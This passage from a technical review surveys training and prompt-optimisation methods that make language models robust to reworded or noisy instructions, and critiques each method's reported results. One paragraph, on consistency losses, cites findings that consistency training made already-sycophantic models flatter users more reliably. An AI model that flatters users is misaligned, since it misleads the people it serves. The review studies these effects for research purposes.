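A set of templates may not include the wording that a model handles worst. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, try to train models to handle such wordings without writing them out. They gave Llama-2-13b-chat 100 requests with ten paraphrases each and compared the model's hidden states. The paraphrase that led to the worst response tended to have hidden states further from those of the original request, and a greater distance went with a larger drop in quality, though the correlation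 was only 0.36.

Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, therefore creates distant hidden states directly. It alternates between an inner loop, which searches for a change to the hidden state, and an outer loop, which trains the model to perform well despite that change. Let *J*₀ be the model's loss on a training example, which is low when the model assigns the reference response a high probability, and let *J*_δ be the loss after adding a vector δ to the hidden state at one layer.

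1. In the inner loop, freeze the model and make δ as large as possible while keeping |*J*_δ − *J*₀| ≤ ε. A penalty grows when the loss goes over this bound and shrinks when it doesn't.
2. In the outer loop, freeze δ and adjust the model to reduce *J*_δ.
3. Mix in ordinary fine-tuning on undisturbed prompts.

The bound is meant to keep δ equivalent to a paraphrase, because a paraphrase shouldn't make a good response much less likely. But a vector can also satisfy the bound because its direction has little effect on the response, even if it doesn't correspond to any wording. The bound also limits how much the inner loop can lower the likelihood of a good response, which leaves the outer loop little to correct.

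Fu and Barez measured win rates, meaning how often a judge model preferred a model's response over GPT-4's. The table shows the average win rate over ten paraphrases and the win rate for the worst one.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, average | Llama-3-8B, worst | Mistral-7B, average | Mistral-7B, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4% | 1.4% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Added paraphrases | 13.8% | 1.8% | 12.4% | 1.6% |
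| Consistency between paraphrases | 11.6% | 3.1% | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing | 15.5% | 2.0% | 14.1% | 1.6% |

The method had the best averages, but worst-case win rates stayed at 2% or below, and for Llama a simple consistency loss did better on the worst paraphrase. The results are also noisy or depend heavily on settings. In a separate experiment on the same model, the method scored 17.9% on average and 5.0% on the worst paraphrase. The difference between the two experiments is larger than the method's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning.

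### CoIPO and the contrast with other tasks

The methods above reward a model for treating prompts alike. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, add a penalty for treating different prompts alike. Their method, contrastive learning-based inverse direct preference optimisation (CoIPO), adapts a common training method, direct preference optimisation, to compare two prompts for one response instead of two responses to one prompt.

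Each training step uses a clean prompt, a noisy version of it, a clean prompt for an unrelated task, and the correct answer to the original prompt. If *p*ₜ is the model's distribution at token *t* of that answer, the loss is

loss = Σ KL(*p*ₜ(noisy) ‖ *p*ₜ(clean)) − Σ KL(*p*ₜ(noisy) ‖ *p*ₜ(unrelated)).

For example, the noisy prompt could be "Sumarise this reprot in at most 200 wrods" and the unrelated one "Translate this report into French". The first sum pulls the model's predictions for the misspelled request towards those for the clean request. The second pushes them away from its predictions for the translation request, which penalises a model that ignores its instructions.

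Yang and colleagues built the clean and noisy pairs from 25 subsets of FLAN, a large collection of language tasks. They tested the trained models on five classification datasets, using prompts with misspellings, swapped words or distracting additions. The table shows average accuracy on these noisy prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning also used noisy prompts, but did not contrast them with clean ones.

| Model | No further training | Ordinary fine-tuning | CoIPO |
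|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.5% | 76.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.8% | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.5% | 84.0% | 84.9% |

CoIPO's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was 6.7 points in the smallest model but only 0.9 in the largest. Much of the smallest model's gain was also unrelated to noise, because its accuracy on clean prompts rose from 75.3% to 83.9%. Outside the trained tasks, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 70.1% to 74.4% on GSM8K but fell from 35.6% to 32.8% on a programming test.

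The contrast is also coarse. It teaches a model to distinguish a summary request from a translation request, but does not require it to distinguish "at most 200 words" from "at least 200 words". A similar prompt with a different limit would make a harder contrast that is more useful for instruction following.

### Repairing the prompt or correcting the model

Two other approaches leave most or all of the model unchanged. One corrects the instruction before the model uses it, and the other works inside the model to subtract the average effect of noise in the instruction.

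Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, had the model repair its instruction and then do the task using the repaired version. The repair prompt was fixed and included a few examples. In the iterative version, the model repeated the repair until the text stopped changing, up to five times.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 on three classification tasks. A search program damaged the instructions in the ways that lowered accuracy most, so the losses are larger than random typos would cause. Simple repair of the instructions recovered 41.7% of the lost accuracy, and iterative repair recovered 44.3%. Iterative repair recovered 59.2% when it used a model trained on 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean texts. Running several versions of the instruction and taking a vote recovered 33.3%.

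Repair worked much better for misspellings than for swapped words, which can look intentional. The models lost 7.7% of their accuracy with character errors such as "clahsify", and simple repair cut this loss to 1.6%. They lost 17.4% with swapped words, such as "Estimating the emotion" for "Evaluate the sentiment", and repair cut this only to 13.0%.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, instead correct what they call perturbation-induced bias. Let *M*(*x*) be one of the model's internal values for a clean prompt *x*, and δ*x* a random change to the prompt. The bias is the average shift over many such changes:

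bias(*x*) = average of [*M*(*x* + δ*x*) − *M*(*x*)].

If noise pushed the value up as much as down, the average would be zero and there would be nothing to correct. Zhou and colleagues found that for many values it isn't zero, so they subtract an estimate of the shift:

*M**(*x*) = *M*(*x*) − *b*(*x*).

Suppose a model answers "yes" when a score is above zero, and noise in the prompt lowers scores by 0.5 on average. A question that scores +0.3 with a clean prompt then scores −0.2 with a noisy one, and the answer flips to "no". Adding 0.5 restores the score to +0.3. But if the correction also applies to clean prompts, a question that correctly scored −0.3 now scores +0.2, and the model wrongly answers "yes".

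*b*(*x*) can vary with the prompt to reduce this side effect. A linear regression, fitted on clean prompts and many noisy variants of each, predicts the shift from the model's internal features. It needs no correct answers and adds almost no computation to running the model.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on classification tasks on which the models did well with clean prompts and worse with noisy ones. Format noise changed the layout of the prompt template. Text noise added typos, invisible characters and stray markup.

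| Model | Noise | Accuracy lost to noise | Share of loss recovered | Effect on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | Format | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Format | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Format | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Text | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Text | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Text | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |

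The correction is worthwhile only if enough prompts are noisy. For Llama with text noise, it recovers about 14% of accuracy on noisy prompts but loses 16.4% on clean ones, so more than half of the prompts would have to be noisy for it to help overall. For Qwen with format noise, about 15% noisy prompts would be enough. The correction also can't help much when noise lowers "yes" scores and raises "no" scores by similar amounts, unless the regression can distinguish the two cases.

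Most of these tests measure only the first token of an answer. In a preliminary test on longer answers, text noise lowered Qwen-3-8B's GSM8K score by 34.3 points. Correcting an early layer recovered more than 60% of this loss, but correcting a late layer made the results worse.

Repair is more practical for most developers. It works with models whose weights are private, and a person can read the repaired instruction to check whether its meaning has changed. It requires at least one extra call to a model. This hardly matters for a fixed template, which needs repair only once, but when users write their own prompts, every message needs repair. Correcting the bias avoids the extra calls but requires access to the weights and a sample of the expected noise.

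### Stability from ignoring the instruction

Any of these methods could make a model more stable by making it rely less on its instructions. Alajrami and colleagues found a hint of this when they trained Llama-8B on instructions whose words they had shuffled completely. On clean tests, the model did about as well as it did after ordinary training, scoring 62.3% compared with 60.9% on BBH and 58.0% compared with 56.0% on GSM8K. They suggest that the model can work out the task largely from the accompanying text, as with a maths problem that hardly needs the instruction "solve this".

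Robots provide a clearer test, because they may be able to infer the task from what they see. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, studied models that control a simulated robot arm using a camera image and a written instruction. To measure how much a model relied on the instruction, they replaced it with the instruction for a different task in the same scene. If the model still completed the original task, it hadn't needed the instruction.

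On one set of tasks, a model called OpenVLA-OFT fetched the right object 96% of the time even when the instruction named the wrong one, and rewording the instruction had no clear effect. On another set, where ten different goals share one scene, it never succeeded when given the wrong instruction, and rewording lowered its success rate by 10.4 percentage points. A test that only reworded instructions would therefore rate the model as more robust on the first set, where it ignored the instruction.

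The original OpenVLA relied much more on its instructions, and rewording them hurt its performance badly. It had trained on one fixed sentence per task. Li and colleagues trained it further on the same demonstrations, using 210 different phrasings of ten tasks. They gave a control model the same amount of further training with only the original sentences.

| Further training | Original instruction | Reworded | Phrasings withheld from training | Another task's instruction |
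|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% | 2.4% |
| Original sentences only | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% | Not reported |
| Varied phrasings | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 2.8% |

Training on varied phrasings eliminated the drop in performance caused by rewording, even for phrasings the model had never seen. The control shows that extra training alone did not have this effect. The last column shows that the model here was still using its instructions, since otherwise it would have succeeded far more often when given the wrong one.

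Training on one sentence per task, as this experiment did, is extreme. A chatbot has already seen many ways to ask for a summary, so it would gain less from seeing more. Another limitation is that a language model wrote all the phrasings. When one of the researchers checked 240 of those used in testing, 78 seemed to change the task, although leaving these out didn't change the main results.

Li and colleagues also tried voting without further training. The robot worked out an action for each of three rewordings and carried out the one closest to the others. This succeeded 53.2% of the time, not clearly better than the 47.6% for a single rewording. If rewording *k* causes a systematic error *b*ₖ and a random error εₖ, the expected squared error of the average action over *K* rewordings is

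‖average of *b*ₖ‖² + (1/*K*²) × Σ E‖εₖ‖².

Using more rewordings reduces the second term but does not reduce errors that all the rewordings share. Flip-Flop Consistency has the same problem when the majority answer is wrong, and training then makes the shared error permanent.

The text equivalent of the wrong-instruction test is to change a detail in the prompt and check that the response changes with it, as IFEval++ does with some of its cousin prompts. High accuracy on an ordinary benchmark is a weaker check, because the model may be inferring the task from the material.

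### Does a consistency loss add anything?

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train for consistency directly. Standard training grades each response separately, so it can miss faults that appear only when responses are compared. For example, a model might praise an essay when the user claims to have written it and criticise it otherwise, and either response could look reasonable alone. They also argue that checking whether two responses agree is easier than producing a correct one, and often requires no correct answer.

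They don't propose to train on consistency alone, because a model can avoid contradicting itself by always giving the same cautious reply. One of their options is to maximise

*L*(θ) + λ × average φ,

where *L*(θ) is an ordinary training objective and λ sets the weight of consistency. They acknowledge that this could make models too rigid when context should matter. They also cite work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models that the researchers had set up to study it. If a model already flatters users, making it more consistent can make it flatter them more reliably.

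The experiments give this proposal limited support. Li and colleagues found that adding a consistency term to the robot's training on varied phrasings made no measurable difference. In Flip-Flop Consistency, training on the majority answer alone raised F1 by 8.4 points, while the terms that align the templates added only 0.6 points and did not improve agreement. Fu and Barez found that a consistency loss gave both models lower average win rates than adding paraphrases did. CoIPO is the main exception, but its advantage almost disappeared at 72 billion parameters.

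A consistency loss is therefore most worth trying when developers have many prompts but few correct responses, and when the model already answers most of the prompts correctly. Developers who have correct responses can start by training on varied wordings, which is simpler and has worked about as well in most of these comparisons.

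## Adaptive perturbation: altering a prompt according to what each part means

Training on noisy instructions usually applies the same noise to every word of an instruction. This uniform perturbation wastes some changes on words that don't affect the task, and it can also change what the task is. For example, the prompt "Hello, and thanks in advance for your help. Summarise this report in at most 200 words." has 16 words. Half of them are pleasantries, and changing those should not affect the summary, but changing "at", "most" or "200" alters the request. Randomly changing a quarter of the words, as in some of the training data that Alajrami and colleagues used, would affect at least one of those three words 61% of the time.

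Changing a prompt's meaning, such as by replacing "at most 200 words" with "at least 200 words", spoils a training example. In a test, it makes a model that follows instructions correctly look unreliable, because the model follows the new limit but is checked against the old one.

A perturbation method is semantically aware if it takes account of how a change affects the prompt's meaning, usually by allowing only changes that preserve that meaning. It is adaptive if the size or location of the change depends on the part of the prompt being changed or on the model's current state. A method can have one property without the other.

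### TARE: training a prompt against its worst rewordings

Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Magic Words*, use semantically aware perturbation to improve a prompt while leaving the model unchanged. Their method, TARE, searches for a prompt *p* that solves

min over *p* of [ max over *p*′ in *B*(*p*, ρ) of *L*(*p*′) ].

*L* is the average loss on a set of questions, for example the share of wrong answers, and *B*(*p*, ρ) contains all wordings within distance ρ of *p* in meaning. An ordinary optimiser minimises *L*(*p*) alone, so it may choose a prompt that works well only in one exact wording. TARE scores a prompt by the highest loss among the wordings in *B*(*p*, ρ). Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing has a similar two-part structure, but it alters hidden states and trains the model.

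Each round has an inner search for bad rewordings and an outer search for a better prompt:

1. A language model writes *K* rewordings of the current prompt.
2. The model that will use the prompt answers a few questions with each rewording, and TARE picks the rewording with the highest loss.
3. An optimiser model reads the current prompt, the worst rewording, both losses and feedback on what went wrong. It then proposes *M* improved prompts.
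4. TARE writes new rewordings of the current prompt and of each proposal, and selects the prompt whose worst rewording has the lowest loss.
5. It accepts the change only if the new prompt's worst rewording also does at least as well as the old one's on separate validation questions.

### ATARE: changing some parts more than others

TARE may reword any part of a prompt equally freely. Its adaptive version, ATARE, sorts the parts into three tiers:

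| Tier | Examples | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | The task, format rules, prohibitions | Minimal, such as "only" to "just" |
| Method | "Think step by step" | Moderate |
| Style | "You are a helpful assistant" | Free, including a new persona |

In the mathematical version, each part *j* has a weight *w*ⱼ that grows when rewording the part raises the loss. The chance of editing a part is proportional to (1/*w*ⱼ)^β, where β is at least 1. With β = 1 and weights of 0.6 for the constraints, 0.3 for the method and 0.1 for the style, the chances are 11%, 22% and 67%. Parts with higher weights also have less room to change, so in this example the style could change six times as much as the constraints. The radius ρ grows while the prompt keeps improving and shrinks after a rejected change.

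The prompts that Wan and colleagues published use a simpler method. With one prompt, a model sorts the text into the three tiers without seeing any losses, and with another, a model writes rewordings that respect the tiers. The sorting therefore depends on which parts the model expects to be sensitive, and these may not be the parts where changes lower accuracy.

### One round on a short prompt

Suppose a developer starts with "You are a friendly assistant. Identify the report's main findings, then summarise the report in at most 200 words." It works on all three test reports. ATARE writes three rewordings, with these invented results:

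| Rewording | Replies over 200 words |
|---|---|
| A: "You are a cheerful librarian. Work out the report's main findings, then summarise the report in no more than 200 words." | 0 of 3 |
| B: "You are a seasoned editor. Set out the report's main findings, then summarise the report in at most 200 words." | 2 of 3 |
| C: "You are my research assistant. Find the report's main findings, then summarise the report in 200 words or fewer." | 1 of 3 |

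B is the worst rewording. According to the feedback, the model wrote a list of findings before the summary, which made the reply too long. The optimiser proposes ending the original prompt with "Reply with the summary only." ATARE then tests three new rewordings of the original and three of the proposal. If the worst rewording of the original fails on two reports and the worst rewording of the proposal fails on one, the proposal goes on to the validation check.

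The example also shows a weakness in the formula for the weights, which scores each part by the largest rise in loss among the rewordings that changed it. B changed the persona and the method, so both get the full rise of two failures, although the persona probably didn't contribute. The word limit changed only in A and C and gets a rise of one, so the formula rates it as less sensitive than the persona. Averaging over many rounds should reduce such errors, but 12 rounds of three rewordings may not be enough.

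### Gains and cost

Wan and colleagues tested five models on maths problems from GSM8K and three reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard: counting objects, working out when someone was free, and tracking objects as people swap them. A helper model, either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the rewordings, feedback and proposals. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five models and both helpers. TextGrad is an ordinary prompt optimiser that revises a prompt using a model's written criticism.

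| Task | "Think step by step" | TextGrad | TARE | ATARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 84.0% | 88.0% | 91.5% | 92.1% |
| Finding free times | 87.4% | 90.6% | 92.4% | 93.3% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 75.0% | 79.7% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K | 84.2% | 86.4% | 87.5% | 87.3% |

ATARE beat TextGrad by 3.6 points on average, and TARE beat it by 2.6. Weak models gained the most from ATARE. Llama 3 8B gained 6.2 points, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gained only 1.0, having already scored 99% on swapped objects with the simplest prompt. Current models would probably gain even less on these tasks.

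These figures are accuracies with the finished prompt in its exact wording. They show that TARE finds better prompts, but not that those prompts still work when reworded, which was the method's purpose.

It is also unclear how much the search for the worst rewording contributes. Removing this inner search lowered accuracy noticeably, but accuracy fell only slightly when Wan and colleagues cut it to a single rewording per round, which leaves nothing to choose between. Feedback on any reworded prompt may therefore be nearly as useful as feedback on the worst one.

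Each round uses three rewordings, one proposal and three questions, so the model answers 3 × 3 = 9 times in the inner search and 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 times in the outer one. That makes 27 calls per round and 324 over the 12 rounds, compared with 36 for an optimiser that tested only its current prompt on the same questions. If each validation check covers all 100 validation questions of a reasoning task, the checks add at least 1,200 calls. Writing the rewordings, feedback and proposals takes further calls.

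This is a small expense for a developer whose prompt will serve thousands of users. But TextGrad ran for the same number of rounds with fewer calls, so some of the advantage over it may come from the larger call budget. COPRO, the optimiser in the experiments on missing requirements, did almost as well as its improved version when both had the same budget.

### Testing the parts of a prompt separately

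ATARE's tiers assume that some parts of a prompt are more fragile than others. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, tested this by altering one part at a time, so that each effect could be traced to a single part. Their tool PromptAnatomy labels each sentence as role, directive (the task itself), additional information, output format or example. A second tool, ComPerturb, then inserts stray symbols, replaces words with synonyms, deletes words, rewrites a sentence or removes the whole part.

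The experiments covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and three open-weight models on medical questions, Latin translation, password strength and programming. The table shows failure rates averaged over all models and tasks. In the control, the changes left the meaningful parts of the prompt intact.

| Part altered | One sentence rewritten | Whole part deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 53.0% | 53.4% |
| Directive | 59.9% | 84.7% |
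| Additional information | 56.0% | 61.8% |
| Output format | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Examples | 53.7% | 54.8% |
| Control | 54.7% | 61.4% |

The models failed more than half the time even in the control, so the raw failure rates are a poor measure of the damage from an alteration. Rewriting the directive raised the failure rate by about 5 percentage points, while rewriting the role, format or examples did not raise it. Zheng and colleagues report higher failure rates in their main results, partly because they kept only the 20% of altered prompts that had become most improbable as text.

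The paper concludes that changes to meaning do more harm than surface changes, but its results for the directive don't support this. Stray symbols led to failure in 60.4% of cases, synonyms in 59.7% and rewritten sentences in 59.9%. Deleting the directive also removed the material to work on, such as a Latin passage to translate, so the effect of the deletion is less informative than it looks.

The findings agree with ATARE that a role can usually change freely, but disagree about format rules, which ATARE puts in its most sensitive tier. Different scoring probably explains the disagreement. On the medical and password tasks, Zheng and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere, so a model could ignore "answer only yes or no" without penalty. Wan and colleagues required an exact match. A part's sensitivity therefore depends on what the grader checks,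 and a developer whose software reads the output should treat format rules as fragile.

A role can also affect more than style. In Lee and colleagues' tests, models used far more figures with the analyst persona than with the plain-speaker persona. ATARE's instructions allow a complete change of persona, which would change what a user gets from such a prompt.

### Adapting the noise or the wording during training

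Adversarial Noisy Instruction Tuning, a method from Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing NLU in Large Language Models Using Adversarial Noisy Instruction Tuning*, adapts the amount of noise. It first alters the text of the training instructions in one of six ways, such as replacing, shuffling or cutting words. It then disturbs the model's internal representation of the text, starting with a strength proportional to

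1 − β,

where β measures how far the altered text has moved from the original. When the text is already badly distorted, the internal disturbance is small, and when the text has barely changed, it is larger.

Bai and colleagues measured β in two ways. One counts the word edits between the two texts. The other converts both texts into vectors that represent their meaning and takes 1 minus the cosine similarity. With both measures, they averaged β over the whole dataset, so the method adapts to the dataset but not to individual instructions.

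They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on eight datasets for tasks such as finding names in a text. With the best type of noise for each dataset, F1 rose by an average of 1.3 points using word edits and 1.5 points using vectors. Measuring meaning more carefully thus added only 0.2 points. The main experiments compare the method with ordinary fine-tuning and older kinds of adversarial training, but not with a version that keeps the noise at a fixed strength, so they don't show whether adapting the noise helps.

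State-Adaptive Prompt Optimization (SAPO) adapts to the model instead. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training Prompt Matters*, noticed that the wording of a training instruction hardly affects how well a model learns the task itself, but strongly affects how well it does other tasks afterwards. SAPO therefore chooses a new wording before each task:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes 20 rewordings of the task's instruction.
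2. For each rewording, SAPO measures the model's loss on a sample of the training examples, which is low when the model already finds the correct outputs likely.
3. The model trains with the wording that has the lowest loss.

TARE searches for the hardest wording of a prompt, while SAPO searches for the easiest. Shi and colleagues suggest that an easy wording makes better use of what the model has already learned, so training has to change the model less and interferes less with other tasks.

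SAPO was added to four existing methods for training Llama-2 and Qwen3 models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on a series of tasks. In the main comparison, the final score over all tasks rose in all 48 combinations of model, method and benchmark, by an average of 1.4 points out of 100. With the strongest existing method, which also replays old examples, the average gain was 0.8 points.

Shi and colleagues also tested the opposite selection rule. Training with the highest-loss wording lowered the final score by 1.1 points on average, while the lowest-loss wording raised it by 1.1 in the same settings. This is good evidence that lower loss indicates a better wording, and that the gain doesn't come merely from replacing a poor original. SAPO adds only about 15 minutes to training runs of two to three hours.

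### Can a model tell whether the meaning has changed?

TARE, ATARE and SAPO all rely on a language model to write rewordings that preserve the meaning. Their own published examples cast doubt on this:

- Wan and colleagues show a "slightly perturbed" prompt from which the instruction to think step by step has disappeared.
- Shi and colleagues contrast two supposedly equivalent instructions for summarising a product review, but only one of them asks for a "concise" summary.
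- In another of their examples, the original tells the model to choose the more probable option if several seem plausible. Both rewordings leave this rule out.

The instructions given to the rewriting models make such errors more likely. TARE's instructions call for rewordings that keep the intent but may perform worse, ATARE's allow changes to the order of steps, and SAPO's encourage creativity.

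Errors matter most in TARE and ATARE because these methods search for the worst-scoring rewording, which is more likely to be one that has changed the prompt's meaning. Suppose 10% of rewordings change the request, and these always score worst because the grader still checks the original requirements. The search would then pick a faulty rewording 27% of the time when it tries three, and 57% of the time when it tries eight. The true rate of faulty rewordings could be higher than 10%. In the robot experiment by Li and colleagues, 78 of 240 phrasings written by a model seemed to change the task. At that rate, a set of three rewordings would include a faulty one 69% of the time.

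Rewording B in the worked example is a borderline case because "set out the findings" can mean writing them down. A model that listed them may therefore have followed the instruction. The optimiser would then be correcting a fault that the original prompt didn't have.

SAPO is less exposed to this problem because a rewording that no longer matches the training outputs should usually make those outputs less likely. This raises the loss, so SAPO is less likely to choose that rewording.

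Automatic distance measures don't solve the problem. Changing "at most 200 words" to "at least 200 words" takes one word edit, while changing it to "no more than 200 words" takes three, so by edit count the harmless change is the larger distortion. Bai and colleagues' example of noise, which changes "the correct answer" to "the forty answer", also takes one edit. Vectors may do better, but they judged them by their effect on F1 and didn't compare them with people's opinions of what had changed.

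Even dividing a prompt into parts can go wrong. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o label a whole prompt at once, it labelled the user's request as "examples" in one case and left out two sentences in another. When the models instead labelled one sentence at a time, with up to two sentences of context on either side, GPT-4o made no errors and Gemma-3-12B labelled 88% of prompts without an error. ATARE's published instructions call for sorting the whole prompt at once, so ATARE may be prone to the same mistakes.

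A more promising approach is to check each rewording against explicit requirements, as the checker for IFEval++ did. A developer can list the requirements for a fixed prompt, but the check would still miss changes to anything left off the list, such as the word "concise".

### From developers' prompts to users' messages

TARE and ATARE improve the instructions that a developer writes once and places before every question. The experiments left the benchmark questions unchanged. In a finished application, the developer's prompt stays fixed while each user phrases the question differently. A prompt that still works when reworded may still fail when a user writes "how many fruits i got" instead of a tidy question.

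TARE is based on an idea from neural network training, where solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights often work better on new data. A prompt that tolerates rewording might likewise work better on unfamiliar questions. The higher accuracy on unseen test questions fits this, but those questions came from the same clean benchmarks as the training questions.

The evaluation of SAPO has a similar gap. Shi and colleagues tested each task with the wording they had selected for training on it. Someone using the trained model would not know that wording, and the experiments don't show how the model performs with a different one.

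Adaptive perturbation also requires a prompt with several parts. Zheng and colleagues added missing parts to their prompts before testing, so that every prompt had a role, background, format rules and examples. Most chatbot users write much shorter prompts. For example, "Summarise this report in at most 200 words" has no greeting or persona to vary, and under ATARE's rules nearly all of it belongs in the tier that should hardly change.

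A developer could use IFEval++ to compare an ordinary system prompt directly with one optimised with ATARE. They could run the same groups of cousin prompts under each system prompt and measure how often a model passes every prompt in a group.
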